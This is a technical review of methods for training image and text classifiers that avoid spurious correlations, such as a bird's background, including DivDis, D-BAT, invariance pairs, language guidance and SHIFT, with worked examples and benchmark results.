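*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that additive features can be enough for standard training to handle new combinations of two-valued attributes, provided the features for different attributes are also orthogonal. This means that changing the background moves the embedding at a right angle to the direction it moves when the bird changes. The proof uses the fact that standard training of a linear classifier tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

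The earlier example of a network with one bird feature and one background feature, each 0 for land and 1 for water, shows why this helps. When waterbirds on land are missing, the landbirds are at $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the waterbirds are at $(1,1)$. The closest points from opposite classes are $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, which differ only in the bird feature. The boundary with the widest margin lies halfway between them and does not depend on the background, so it also classifies the missing group at $(1,0)$ correctly.

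When the two features are completely correlated, only the groups $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ remain. The widest-margin classifier now weights both features equally, so the two missing groups lie exactly on its boundary. As in last-layer retraining, a feature with a larger range would have more influence, even if that feature is the background.

Real features are only partly additive. Uselis and colleagues found that a sum of separate parts could explain between 40% and 60% of the variation in the embeddings of pretrained CLIP, SigLIP and DINO networks, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Networks with more additive embeddings also did better on new combinations, though this correlation doesn't prove that additivity was the cause.

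*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to predict two attributes with three values each. Each value appeared with two of the three values of the other attribute, so the training data contained six of the nine combinations. These six form a single cluster, and the hull covers the other three. The network was nearly perfect on the combinations it had trained on, but its accuracy at recognising digits fell by around 78% on the new ones, even though the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the test data. Standard training therefore doesn't necessarily infer a missing group, even when being in the hull makes that possible.

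Some networks were trained on completely correlated data, where each value of one attribute appeared with only one value of the other. Their accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on new combinations when they were trained on up to four times as many images. Adding new combinations to the training data helped much more than adding images of the old ones.

The networks in these experiments developed strongly additive features only after training on more than 75% of the combinations. If features are already additive, two combinations per value can be enough to classify all the others, according to a theorem in the same paper. But a network trained from scratch may need to be trained on most of the combinations before it learns such features, which would leave few missing groups to infer.

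Another option is to build the separation into the network's design. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests more than 5,000 image models on new combinations of attributes and proposes Attribute Invariant Networks, whose architecture favors handling attributes separately. These networks did significantly better on new combinations than standard designs, with only slightly more parameters.

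## Can unlabelled data from deployment stand in for the missing group?

Compositional Risk Minimization infers a missing group from the groups that are present, so it can't help when the correlation is complete. But a developer may also have unlabeled images from deployment. People who try out a bird app might upload thousands of photographs, including some of gulls on beaches and sparrows beside ponds. Without labels, these photographs don't prove the background rule wrong, but they are still useful because the bird rule and the background rule classify those gulls and sparrows differently.

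Diversification methods use such images to train two or more models that all fit the labeled training data but give different answers on the unlabeled target data. Someone then labels a few target images, and the developer keeps the model that classifies them best. Two prominent examples are DivDis, by Lee and colleagues, and D-BAT, by Pagliardini and colleagues.

### Two heads with independent answers

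DivDis trains one network with several last layers, called heads. The heads share the network's features, but each has its own weights and makes its own predictions. Lee and colleagues used two heads in most of their experiments. With heads $f_1$ and $f_2$, the training objective is

$$C(f_1) + C(f_2) + \lambda_1\, I(f_1, f_2) + \lambda_2\,\big(R(f_1) + R(f_2)\big),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are adjustable weights. $C$ is the usual classification loss on the training images, so both heads have to fit the training labels. $I$ is the mutual information between the heads' predictions $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ on the target images:

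$$I(f_1, f_2) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_1)\,p(\hat{y}_2)\big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The mutual information is zero when the heads' predictions are independent, meaning that knowing one head's prediction doesn't help in guessing the other's.

The goal is independence rather than maximum disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite of another head's answer would disagree with it on every image while using exactly the same feature. Mutual information is high for both identical and opposite answers, so minimizing it discourages both.

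Suppose the target data consist of a gull at sea, a gull on a beach, a sparrow on grass and a sparrow on a lake. If both heads use the background, their answers always match, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The gull at sea and the sparrow on grass resemble the training images, so the training labels largely determine both heads' answers for them. But one head can change its answers for the gull on the beach and the sparrow on the lake without fitting the training data any worse. If it changes both, it follows the bird rule, and the mutual information falls to zero.

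A head could also become independent by giving every target image the same label. The regulariser $R$ discourages this:

$$R(f_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

It compares how often a head predicts each class on the target images with $p(y)$, the class proportions the developer expects. Lee and colleagues suggest using the training data's proportions if the target data are likely to be similar.

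On Waterbirds, that choice would also reveal some information about the right feature. Without counterexamples, 23% of the training images show waterbirds. In the evenly split images, about 22% show waterbirds but 50% have a water background, so the regulariser would favour a head that classifies by the bird rather than the background. This information can't explain most of DivDis's success, because worst-group accuracy was 77.5% without the regulariser and 82.4% with it.

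To choose between the heads, Lee and colleagues rank the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ and request labels for the top few. With two heads and two classes, each label for an image on which the heads disagree supports exactly one head. For example, if the gull on the beach is labelled "waterbird", the label supports the head that uses the bird.

### A second model that disagrees with the first

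D-BAT trains separate networks, one after another. The first gets standard training and will probably learn whichever feature is easiest. The second minimizes its usual loss on the training data plus a weight $\alpha$ times an agreement loss on the unlabeled images. For an image $x$, the agreement loss is

$$\mathcal{A}(x) = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1(1)$ is the first model's probability for "waterbird", $p_2(0)$ is the second model's probability for "landbird", and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities.

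Suppose the first model uses the background and gives the gull on the beach a 10% probability of being a "waterbird". If the second model also gives it 10%, the expression in brackets is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. If the second model gives it 90%, the expression is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. To get the lower loss, the second model must therefore use a feature that points to "waterbird" here and also fits the training labels, such as the bird itself.

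Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, but found that this was unstable and could lose the simple solution that standard training finds. They wanted to keep that solution because a developer doesn't know in advance whether the simplest feature is spurious.

They prove that the method works in a simplified setting. Two yes-or-no features are completely correlated in the training data, the first model uses only one of them, and the unlabelled data contain the two mismatched combinations in equal numbers. The second model then uses only the other feature.

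In their experiments, D-BAT helped on several datasets with complete correlation. On images that joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, accuracy rose from 50.0% with standard training to 73.3%. When the photograph showed a coat or a dress, it rose from 52.9% to 94.8%. (Their Waterbirds experiment used the ordinary version, which contains counterexamples.)

The unlabeled images helped even when they showed different classes. When the researchers joined digits to photographs of other things, such as frogs and cats, accuracy on cars and trucks still rose, but only to 58.0%. With other kinds of clothing, accuracy on coats and dresses reached 89.0%. The unlabeled images helped because the digit and the photograph no longer went together. The result also depended on labeled counterexamples, because the researchers chose between the two models by their accuracy on validation images with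 random digits.

### Where the missing information comes from

DivDis, using 16 target labels, reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC, the version without counterexamples, compared with 7.0% for standard training. It reached 71.5% on MultiNLI-CC and between 67.1% and 85.6% on the four versions of CelebA.

However, the unlabeled data for Waterbirds-CC were the benchmark's original validation images, and half of those came from the two missing groups. The network therefore got information about those groups from both the unlabeled images and the 16 labels. Lee and colleagues showed that most examples of a group don't need labels, but not that a network can manage without any examples of it.

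Target labels alone helped very little. When Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently and used target labels to choose the better one, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%, because neither network relied enough on the bird. The theorem by Ben-David and colleagues shows that unlabeled images alone aren't enough either, because they don't reveal whether "waterbird" refers to the bird or the background.

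More impressively, DivDis did better with four target labels than standard training or DFR did with 128. But the other two methods didn't use the unlabeled images, so the comparison mainly shows how many labels those images can replace.

DivDis needs so few labels because it uses them only to choose between finished classifiers. Lee and colleagues prove that

$$m = \frac{2\,(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

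randomly chosen labels are enough to pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the error rates of the best two. With two heads, a gap of 50 percentage points and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, the formula gives 36 labels.

That figure is very cautious for birds. If one head follows the bird rule perfectly and the other follows the background rule, a single labeled bird on a mismatched background is enough to identify the better head. When half the target images are mismatched, five random images include at least one mismatch 97% of the time. But if only 1% are mismatched, even 100 random images include none 37% of the time, so choosing images on which the heads disagree matters much more. On the digit-and-photograph images, one label chosen this way was enough to find the better head.

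Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on chest X-rays, where a drain can indicate a collapsed lung. They sampled the unlabeled images so that half showed a drain. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. For patients without a drain, AUC rose from 0.717 with standard training to 0.737, a much smaller improvement than on Waterbirds-CC. For patients with a drain, it fell slightly, from 0.904 to 0.902.

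### The mix of unlabeled images

Benoit and colleagues found that both methods depend heavily on which unlabeled images they get. They describe the mix by its spurious ratio, the share of images for which a spurious rule gives the correct label:

$$r = P\big(h_{\text{spurious}}(x) = h^{*}(x)\big).$$

Here $h^{*}$ is the correct rule. For the background rule, the ratio is 1 if every bird is on its usual background, 0.5 if birds and backgrounds are balanced, and 0 if every bird is on the wrong background.

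The four bird images can show why the two methods prefer different mixes. Suppose one model follows the background rule, and compare the possible rules for the other model. The balanced set contains all four images, and the reversed set contains only the gull on the beach and the sparrow on the lake. Each cell gives the share of images on which the two models agree, followed by their mutual information:

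| Other model | Fits the training labels | Balanced set | Reversed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Background rule** | yes | 100%, 1 bit | 100%, 1 bit |
| **AND rule** | yes | 75%, 0.31 bits | 50%, 0 bits |
| **OR rule** | yes | 75%, 0.31 bits | 50%, 0 bits |
| **Bird rule** | yes | 50%, 0 bits | 0%, 1 bit |
| **Opposite of the background rule** | no | 0%, 1 bit | 0%, 1 bit |

DivDis penalizes mutual information, which leads to the bird rule on the balanced set. On the reversed set, the bird rule always gives the opposite answer to the background rule, so DivDis penalizes it as much as a copy of the background rule. D-BAT penalizes agreement, which leads to the bird rule on the reversed set. On the balanced set, mislabeling the gull at sea and the sparrow on grass also lowers D-BAT's agreement loss, but this conflicts with the training labels.

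Benoit and colleagues proved a similar result for points in a square and tested it on images. To make the comparison fair, they also ran a version of DivDis that trains its models one after another. On the digit-and-photograph images, D-BAT worked best with a ratio of 0 and DivDis with a ratio of 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the ratio moved away from these values. Adjusting the weight on the diversification loss for each ratio didn't solve the problem. At a ratio of 1, both methods fell to chance, as expected, because the unlabeled images then had the same gap as the training data.

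The effect was much weaker on CelebA portraits, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious attribute:

| Spurious ratio | D-BAT, average accuracy | Sequential DivDis, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| **0.5** | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| **1** | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method was still best at the predicted ratio, but using the other method's preferred ratio lowered accuracy by less than two points. Accuracy stayed well above chance even at a ratio of 1. Pagliardini and colleagues also got their 73.3% and 94.8% with balanced unlabeled images, which should be a poor mix for D-BAT. The 30-point drop is therefore possible but not typical.

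In practice, ordinary photographs probably have a ratio above 0.5, because gulls spend a lot of time near water. On the digit-and-photograph images, Benoit and colleagues found that both methods got worse as the ratio rose from 0.5 to 1. The 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC comes from a perfectly balanced set, which is the best case for DivDis. Developers usually can't calculate the ratio for their own images without labels, though they could estimate it from a small labeled sample. Benoit and colleagues suggest combining the two losses according to such an estimate or collecting unlabeled images with a suitable mix.

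Their own runs on Waterbirds-CC scored lower than the original paper's, at 70.5% for DivDis and 67.7% for D-BAT, even though they assumed that the developer always picks the better model. They used a different copy of the dataset and turned off DivDis's data augmentation. These were the best results among ten combinations of network and pretraining, and with some of the others, diversification did worse than standard training.

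### Training more than two models

Two models might both miss the right feature, but Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from training more. On Waterbirds-CC, the best of two D-BAT models scored 57.1% with a pretrained vision transformer, and so did the best of three, four or five. With a different pretrained network, DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%. DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few.

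They also proved that diversity doesn't guarantee a good model. With some image counts, such as four, there can be $2n-1$ models for $n$ unlabeled images such that any two agree on at most half the images and none gets more than half of them right. For the gull at sea, the gull on the beach, the sparrow on grass and the sparrow on the lake, the correct labels are W, W, L, L, where W stands for waterbird and L for landbird. These seven sets of answers meet the condition:

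- WLWL
- LWLW
- WLLW
- LWWL
- WWWW
- LLLL
- LLWW

A flexible enough network could produce any of these answers and still fit its training images. Diversification therefore works only if the network's inductive bias makes it likely to learn meaningful rules such as "use the bird".

More heads can help when the data contain more than two predictive features. Lee and colleagues tested this with images made of four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the label. With four heads instead of two, the best accuracy for recognising house numbers rose from 66.5% to 75.1%, and for clothing from 62.5% to 66.1%. For the hardest picture, a small photograph, it rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, barely better than guessing.

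The second model can also learn to disagree with the first by detecting which images are unlabeled. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that D-BAT fails this way if telling the training images from the unlabeled ones is easier than learning another feature. Suppose the app's photographs are slightly darker than the training images. The second model could follow the background on bright images and predict the opposite of what the background suggests on dark ones. It would fit the training data and disagree with the first model on every uploaded photograph without learning anything about birds.

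These experiments used either partial or complete correlation, so it is still unclear how well the methods handle a single missing group. If only waterbirds on land are missing, the bird rule and the AND rule both fit the training data and differ only on that group. Unlabelled waterbirds on land could separate the two rules, and one label would then be enough to choose between them. But the models would have to agree on the other three groups, so fewer target images would push them to disagree.

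### Using another model's labels

A developer could instead label the target images with an existing classifier and train a new model on those labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied this kind of training with a weak model as the teacher and a stronger pretrained model as the student. The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher, and the researchers call the difference in accuracy the gain.

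They varied the share of minority examples in the teacher's labeled data and in the student's unlabeled data. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, adding minority examples to the unlabeled data increased the student's gain over the teacher. When the teacher had learned from data with a spurious correlation, making the unlabeled data more balanced reduced that gain, and because the teacher was the same, this meant the student was less accurate.

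Their theory gives a reason. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority share in the teacher's labeled data and $\eta_u$ the share in the unlabeled data. In a linear model where teacher and student represent the groups very differently, the student's extra error from the spurious correlation is proportional to

$$(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2.$$

For a teacher trained on 5% minority examples, this quantity is 81 times as large when minority examples make up 50% of the unlabeled data as when they make up 10%.

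In the bird example, a teacher that follows the background rule labels every gull on a beach "landbird". The student then trains on counterexamples with the wrong labels, which are evidence against the bird rule. DivDis and D-BAT avoid this because they never treat a biased model's predictions on the target images as correct.

Liu and colleagues improved the results by retraining the student on only the images it was most confident about, with a loss less sensitive to wrong labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 21% in relative terms. When the teacher was biased, this selection tended to remove minority images, so it probably helped partly by discarding images the teacher had mislabeled.

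In three of their four datasets, the minority groups were rare rather than absent, making up 0.5% or 5% of the original training data. In the fourth, ImageNet-9, they were absent. The gain there also fell as the unlabeled data became more balanced, but ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group, so only average accuracy is available.

### Abstaining when the models disagree

A developer who can't tell which model is right can keep both and act only when they agree. This is a form of selective prediction, in which a classifier abstains from doubtful cases. As *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains, a person or a stronger model can then decide those cases, or someone can collect more data.

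An ordinary classifier's confidence is a poor guide to when it should abstain, because a network that relies on the background may label a gull on a beach a landbird with very high confidence. Averaging the predictions of two models can work better. If one gives "waterbird" a probability of 5% and the other gives it 95%, the average is 50%, which indicates that the image needs checking.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested this idea on photographs of unfamiliar objects. They trained ensembles of four models on five classes of photographs, using five other classes as the unlabeled data for D-BAT, and then tested them on images from a different collection. Ordinary ensembles, whose models are trained independently, were often more than 90% confident about these images. The D-BAT ensembles were mostly less than 70% confident, and their accuracy on familiar classes was slightly lower, at 91.2%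 instead of 92%.

Two other papers, neither about spurious correlations, suggest that the value of disagreement depends on how the models come to differ. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) predicts numerical values from tables of data. On 18 of 20 datasets, disagreement among five independently trained networks was a worse guide to when to abstain than the width of the networks' own prediction intervals. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) instead compares models that reflect different possible errors in the training labels. Using their disagreement to skip 20% of a set of laboratory experiments made the success rate of the rest 10.7% higher than using ordinary confidence scores did.

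Several recent methods train for disagreement directly, but they don't all suit a missing group:

- *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to agree on clear images and differ on blurred ones, so it doesn't need images from deployment. But blurring a gull at sea doesn't separate the gull from the water.
- *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains heads to develop different biases on unlabeled data and treats images on which they disagree as outliers. A gull on a beach could then count as an outlier, although it would be one of the most useful images to label.
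- *CHASE* (2026) compares competing explanations of an input and can abstain, but it learns when to do so from simulated cases that are already marked as ambiguous.

The training losses may also need improvement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines two earlier methods that use disagreement to estimate how badly a model might do on new data. It proves that minimizing their losses doesn't always maximize disagreement, and proposes a replacement loss that could also be used in methods like D-BAT.

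Abstaining requires little human checking only if mismatches are rare. If 5% of the birds seen in deployment are on an unusual background, a bird model and a background model disagree on 5% of the images, and a person can probably check those. If half are, the person has to check half the images. Abstaining also fails without warning if both models use the background, because they then agree on the wrong answer.

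The checked images are useful beyond the immediate decision because their labels show which model is right. After checking a few images of gulls on beaches, the developer could stop using the background model or add the new images to the training data. *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2026) also uses newly requested labels to make a classifier more robust. But its training data already contain some counterexamples, with groups of 24 images alongside a majority group of 4,085.

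## Can people supply what the data lack?

Someone who builds a bird classifier usually knows that the bird decides the label and the background doesn't. The proof about the bird world and the background world doesn't limit someone who knows this. But getting this knowledge into the network is hard, because the training labels are the same in both worlds.

When bird type and background are completely correlated, the training data give no reason to classify by the bird rather than the background, and they include no images that break the usual pairing. A person can supply the reason in one word, but the means of telling the two features apart has to come from another source, such as edited images or a model trained on other data.

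### Pairs of images

*Invariance Pair Guidance*, a method as well as the title of a paper, uses pairs of images that show the same bird on two different backgrounds. A network that ignores the background should treat both images alike. *Invariance Pair Guidance* compares how the network reaches its answers, as well as the answers themselves. For each feature $d$ and class $k$, it multiplies the feature's value $z_d$ by the last layer's weight $\theta_{k,d}$:

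$$R_{d,k} = z_d\,\theta_{k,d}.$$

Adding these products over all features, plus a constant, gives the score for class $k$, so $R$ records what each feature contributes. The alignment loss is the average distance between the two matrices in each of $n$ pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert R_i - R'_i\rVert.$$

The earlier network has one feature $b$ for the bird and one feature $s$ for the background. If its score for "waterbird" is $w_b b + w_s s$, the contributions are $w_b$ and $w_s$ for a gull at sea, and $w_b$ and 0 for the same gull on a beach. The distance between these two pairs is $|w_s|$, so the alignment loss is zero only if the background has no weight. Setting every weight to zero would also make this loss zero, so a second loss keeps the contributions for different classes at least a fixed distance apart.

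Each training step then has three parts:

1. Draw some pairs and calculate the disagreement rate, the share of pairs in which the network gives the two images different answers.
2. Adjust the network to reduce the two losses on the pairs. The direction and size of this adjustment is the corrective gradient.
3. Adjust the network on ordinary training images. If the disagreement rate is at or above a threshold $\tau$, rescale the ordinary gradient to a fraction $\alpha$ of the corrective gradient's length. Otherwise, let it be up to twice as long as the corrective gradient.

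The researchers tested this on Waterbirds-100, which Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) created for *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*. The dataset has 3,694 landbirds on land, 1,101 waterbirds on water and no counterexamples. Worst-group accuracy rose from 37.9% with standard training to 83.9% with 40 pairs and 86.3% with 124. Using 1,208 pairs raised it only to 87.0%.

The threshold played no part in the main result. The researchers searched for good settings and chose $\tau = 0$, and a disagreement rate can't be below zero, so the stricter rule applied at every step. But limiting the ordinary gradient seems important. When the ordinary loss and the alignment loss were applied without rescaling, worst-group accuracy was 33.1%, no better than with standard training. With $\tau = 0.9$, where the stricter rule would rarely apply, accuracy was still about 78%.

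### The pairs contain counterexamples

Pasting a waterbird onto a land background creates an image from a missing group. The second loss also uses the bird's label, so the network in effect learned from 124 labeled counterexamples, about half the number in the original Waterbirds training set. The researchers also tuned their settings on the benchmark's validation images, which include 599 from the two missing groups.

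The result is better evidence that a small number of edited images can replace photographs of unseen groups than it is of extrapolation to those groups, which is how the paper presents it. The paper doesn't report how well standard training does with the same pasted images added to the training set, so it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the pairing. The pairing probably matters, because adding minority images to the training set made poor use of the labels in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

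Waterbirds is also an unusually easy dataset to edit, because every bird comes with an outline. Most photographs don't have one, so someone has to draw it or use a program that can change the background automatically.

### Errors in generated images

In the CelebA portraits, the label is blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender. *Invariance Pair Guidance* prompted an image-editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext, to change each person's apparent gender and keep the hair colour. Sometimes the model changed the hair colour anyway or left the gender as it was. In other cases it altered the person's skin tone, accessories or head position.

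An error like this can reverse the purpose of a pair. If one portrait has blond hair and the other has brown hair, the alignment loss pushes the network to ignore hair colour, which is the core feature. The researchers generated three candidates for each portrait and discarded failed edits, but some differences remained. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7% with 1,208 pairs, still well below the 88.9% that they list for Group DRO. (The training data included blond men, so this wasn't a test with a missing group.)

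Imperfect pairs can still be useful. In a test with coloured digits, accuracy was 72.8% with the best pairs, which showed the same image of a handwritten digit in two colours. It fell to 62.6% with random pairs of different images of the same digit, which was still far above the 16.1% from standard training. However, this dataset contained counterexamples.

A developer could skip the pairs and add generated images directly to the training set. Suppose a program is meant to produce gulls on grass, and the developer labels all its images "waterbird". If the program leaves the water in place, the image is another example from a majority group. If it turns the gull into something like a pheasant, the label is wrong, and the image counts as evidence against the bird rule. When the real data have no gulls on grass, there are no correct examples to outweigh such mistakes.

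A consistent artifact in the generated images could do more damage. If they are all slightly smoother than real photographs and all show a bird on the wrong background, a network could learn to reverse the background rule for smooth images, as D-BAT's second model could for darker photographs. Also generating some birds on their usual backgrounds would help, because smoothness would no longer indicate whether bird and background match.

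Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods and found that Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation worked most consistently. It adds training images that a program has edited to change the classifier's answer. Their training data had some minority images, though very few, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work when a group has none.

### Pointing to the bird

Describing the core feature takes less work than making pairs. Petryk and colleagues guided a network with two phrases, "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". Their method has three steps:

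1. CLIP compares each training image with the phrases.
2. A standard technique called Grad-CAM produces a map $A$ of the areas that make the image match the phrases, with values between 0 and 1.
3. A separate network learns from the usual labels, with a penalty if its answer is sensitive to pixels outside those areas.

For $m$ training images, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\frac{dy}{dX_i}\,(1-A_i)\right|,$$

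where $dy/dX_i$ measures how much the network's output changes when each pixel of image $i$ changes slightly, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network needs neither CLIP nor the phrases after training.

On Waterbirds-100, worst-group accuracy rose from 34.3% to 56.7%. CLIP alone scored only 43.5% at telling "landbird" from "waterbird", so the guided network wasn't simply copying CLIP's answers. CLIP mostly supplied where the bird was in the image, and the training labels supplied which kind it was.

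The researchers then made the background the core feature. They kept the same training images and labels but switched to phrases such as "a photo of a landscape". Worst-group accuracy on this reversed task rose from 72.9% to 80.2%. The original and reversed tasks are the two worlds from the proof, which share a training set, and changing the phrases moved the network towards the intended feature in each.

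(*Invariance Pair Guidance* lists 72.9% as the guided network's score on the reversed task, but that was the score without guidance. Its own score of 86.7% is therefore 6.5 points better than language guidance, not 13.8.)

Language guidance was much less effective than pairs on the bird task. One likely reason is that CLIP's maps have only seven by seven cells, so a single cell can easily contain both a bird and some of the background. Petryk and colleagues also checked whether the most influential point in each test image lay on the bird. Guidance raised the share of images where it did from 46.5% to only 59.3%.

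People can also mark the bird directly. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) uses boxes around the birds in a random 1% of the training images (about 48). The comparison in *Invariance Pair Guidance* includes three versions of this approach, with worst-group accuracies between 41.0% and 56.1%. The best version did about as well as language guidance.

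More precise information seems to help. The one established method that did well in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments used the exact outline of every bird. Newer vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL can also follow an instruction to ignore the background, without any training on the task.

### Judging features inside the network

Boxes and phrases help little when the spurious attribute appears throughout a text. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead had a person judge the features a classifier used. They tested their method, SHIFT, on biographies of professors and nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

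The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally, and a single one rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of items from a much larger dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{v}_i.$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for most features in any given text. The features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. For example, one feature might respond to language about women.

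SHIFT then works as follows:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance on the training data depends on each feature, and keep the most influential ones.
2. Have a person look at texts that activate each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still at zero.

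The first step produced 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. After they removed these, the classifier's worst-group accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Its answers now matched the person's gender 54.0% of the time, down from 87.4% and close to the 50% expected if gender made no difference.

They also tried using balanced data to choose 55 features, by removing those that contributed most to predicting gender. Worst-group accuracy was then only 62.9%, so human judgement did better than this particular way of using counterexamples.

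Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test with two larger models. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard training** | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| **SHIFT without retraining** | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| **SHIFT with retraining** | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
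| **Training on balanced data** | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

Retraining made an especially large difference for Gemma-2-2B. It helps even on the same biased biographies because the classifier can't easily use the gender features again once they are set to zero, so it has to fit the labels using the other features. In all three models, the result was within three points of training on balanced data.

The method still depends on information from outside the biographies. The autoencoders had learned from large collections of ordinary text, which presumably mention many male nurses and female professors. Those examples could have helped the autoencoders represent gender and profession separately.

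### Why a direction can't come from the same data

An easier approach is to find the direction that represents the background in the network's features and remove it. Researchers often look for such a direction with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from the features. This can't work if bird and background are completely correlated in all the available data. A probe for the background would have the same inputs and labels as a probe for the bird, so the same algorithm would return the same direction for both.

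In the network with features $b$ and $s$, the widest-margin probe weights both equally, as before. Removing the probe's direction leaves only the difference $b - s$, which is zero for every training image. The network could then no longer distinguish landbirds from waterbirds in the training data.

The problem arises even when the correlation is far from complete. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe for an unwanted concept can also use features of the main task, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Using both can give the probe a wider margin.

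One experiment tested a method that repeatedly trains a probe to detect an unwanted concept, then removes the direction the probe finds from the model's representation. The classifiers didn't use the concept to begin with, so a successful removal should have changed nothing. On an artificial text task, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, and it fell faster when the concept and label were more strongly correlated. Stopping when accuracy began to drop wasn't safe either. In one case where concept and label agreed 80% of the time, the classifier had already come to rely on the concept by then.

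The same mixing occurs in images. In CelebA, beards and neckties appear almost exclusively in pictures of men. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that the directions for the two were nearly the same, and that moving a generated portrait along the "necktie" direction also added facial hair. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) attributes this kind of overlap to training each direction without information about the other concepts.

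Some methods add an assumption to keep the main task's features intact. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for a transformation $P$ of the features $x$ that removes their covariance with the unwanted concept $z$ but preserves their covariance with the label $y$:

$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,z) = 0, \qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \mathrm{Cov}(x,y).$$

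If $y$ and $z$ are always equal, the two covariances are the same, so no $P$ can remove one and preserve the other. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the two sets of directions don't overlap.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, instead assume that the two concepts' directions are at right angles and estimate both together. This can help when the correlation is strong but incomplete. When the correlation is complete, swapping the two directions leaves the total loss unchanged, so even if the method found one direction for the bird and one for the background, the data wouldn't show which was which.

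*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how well several methods recover concepts from language models as the correlation between two concepts increases. Probes were reliable up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. Autoencoders trained on the differences between paired inputs performed about equally well even at a correlation of 1. This fits the results with bird images, since a pair can show what changes when one concept changes.

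Their other results are less encouraging for methods like SHIFT. Representing a concept well typically took about ten autoencoder features, so removing one or two could leave much of the concept in place. Changing a single feature also often affected several concepts, even when the feature had seemed to represent only one.

### Costs and blind spots

The experiments required quite different kinds of help:

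| Help from a person | Amount in the experiment | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs** | 124 pairs | Outlines or a reliable image editor |
| **Phrases** | 2 phrases | A model that can find the named object |
| **Boxes** | About 48 images | None beyond ordinary training |
| **Feature judgements** | 67 features | A sparse autoencoder for the model |

Supplying the two phrases takes the least work, provided CLIP can find the object. When CLIP's map missed the bird, the guided network also had trouble ignoring the background. For SHIFT, the human work probably takes much longer than the computing. Yin and colleagues reduced the computing time for Pythia-70M from 258 to 37 seconds by selecting features with a simple regression. But a person who spent two minutes on each feature would need more than two hours to judge 67.

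The methods also differ in how they handle a spurious attribute that nobody has thought of. Swapping backgrounds protects only against reliance on the background. A phrase or a box specifies the core feature instead, so it also discourages the network from using an unnoticed watermark in the corner, though not from using the lighting on the bird. SHIFT can reveal an unexpected attribute if the autoencoder has a feature for it and the person recognises what that feature represents.

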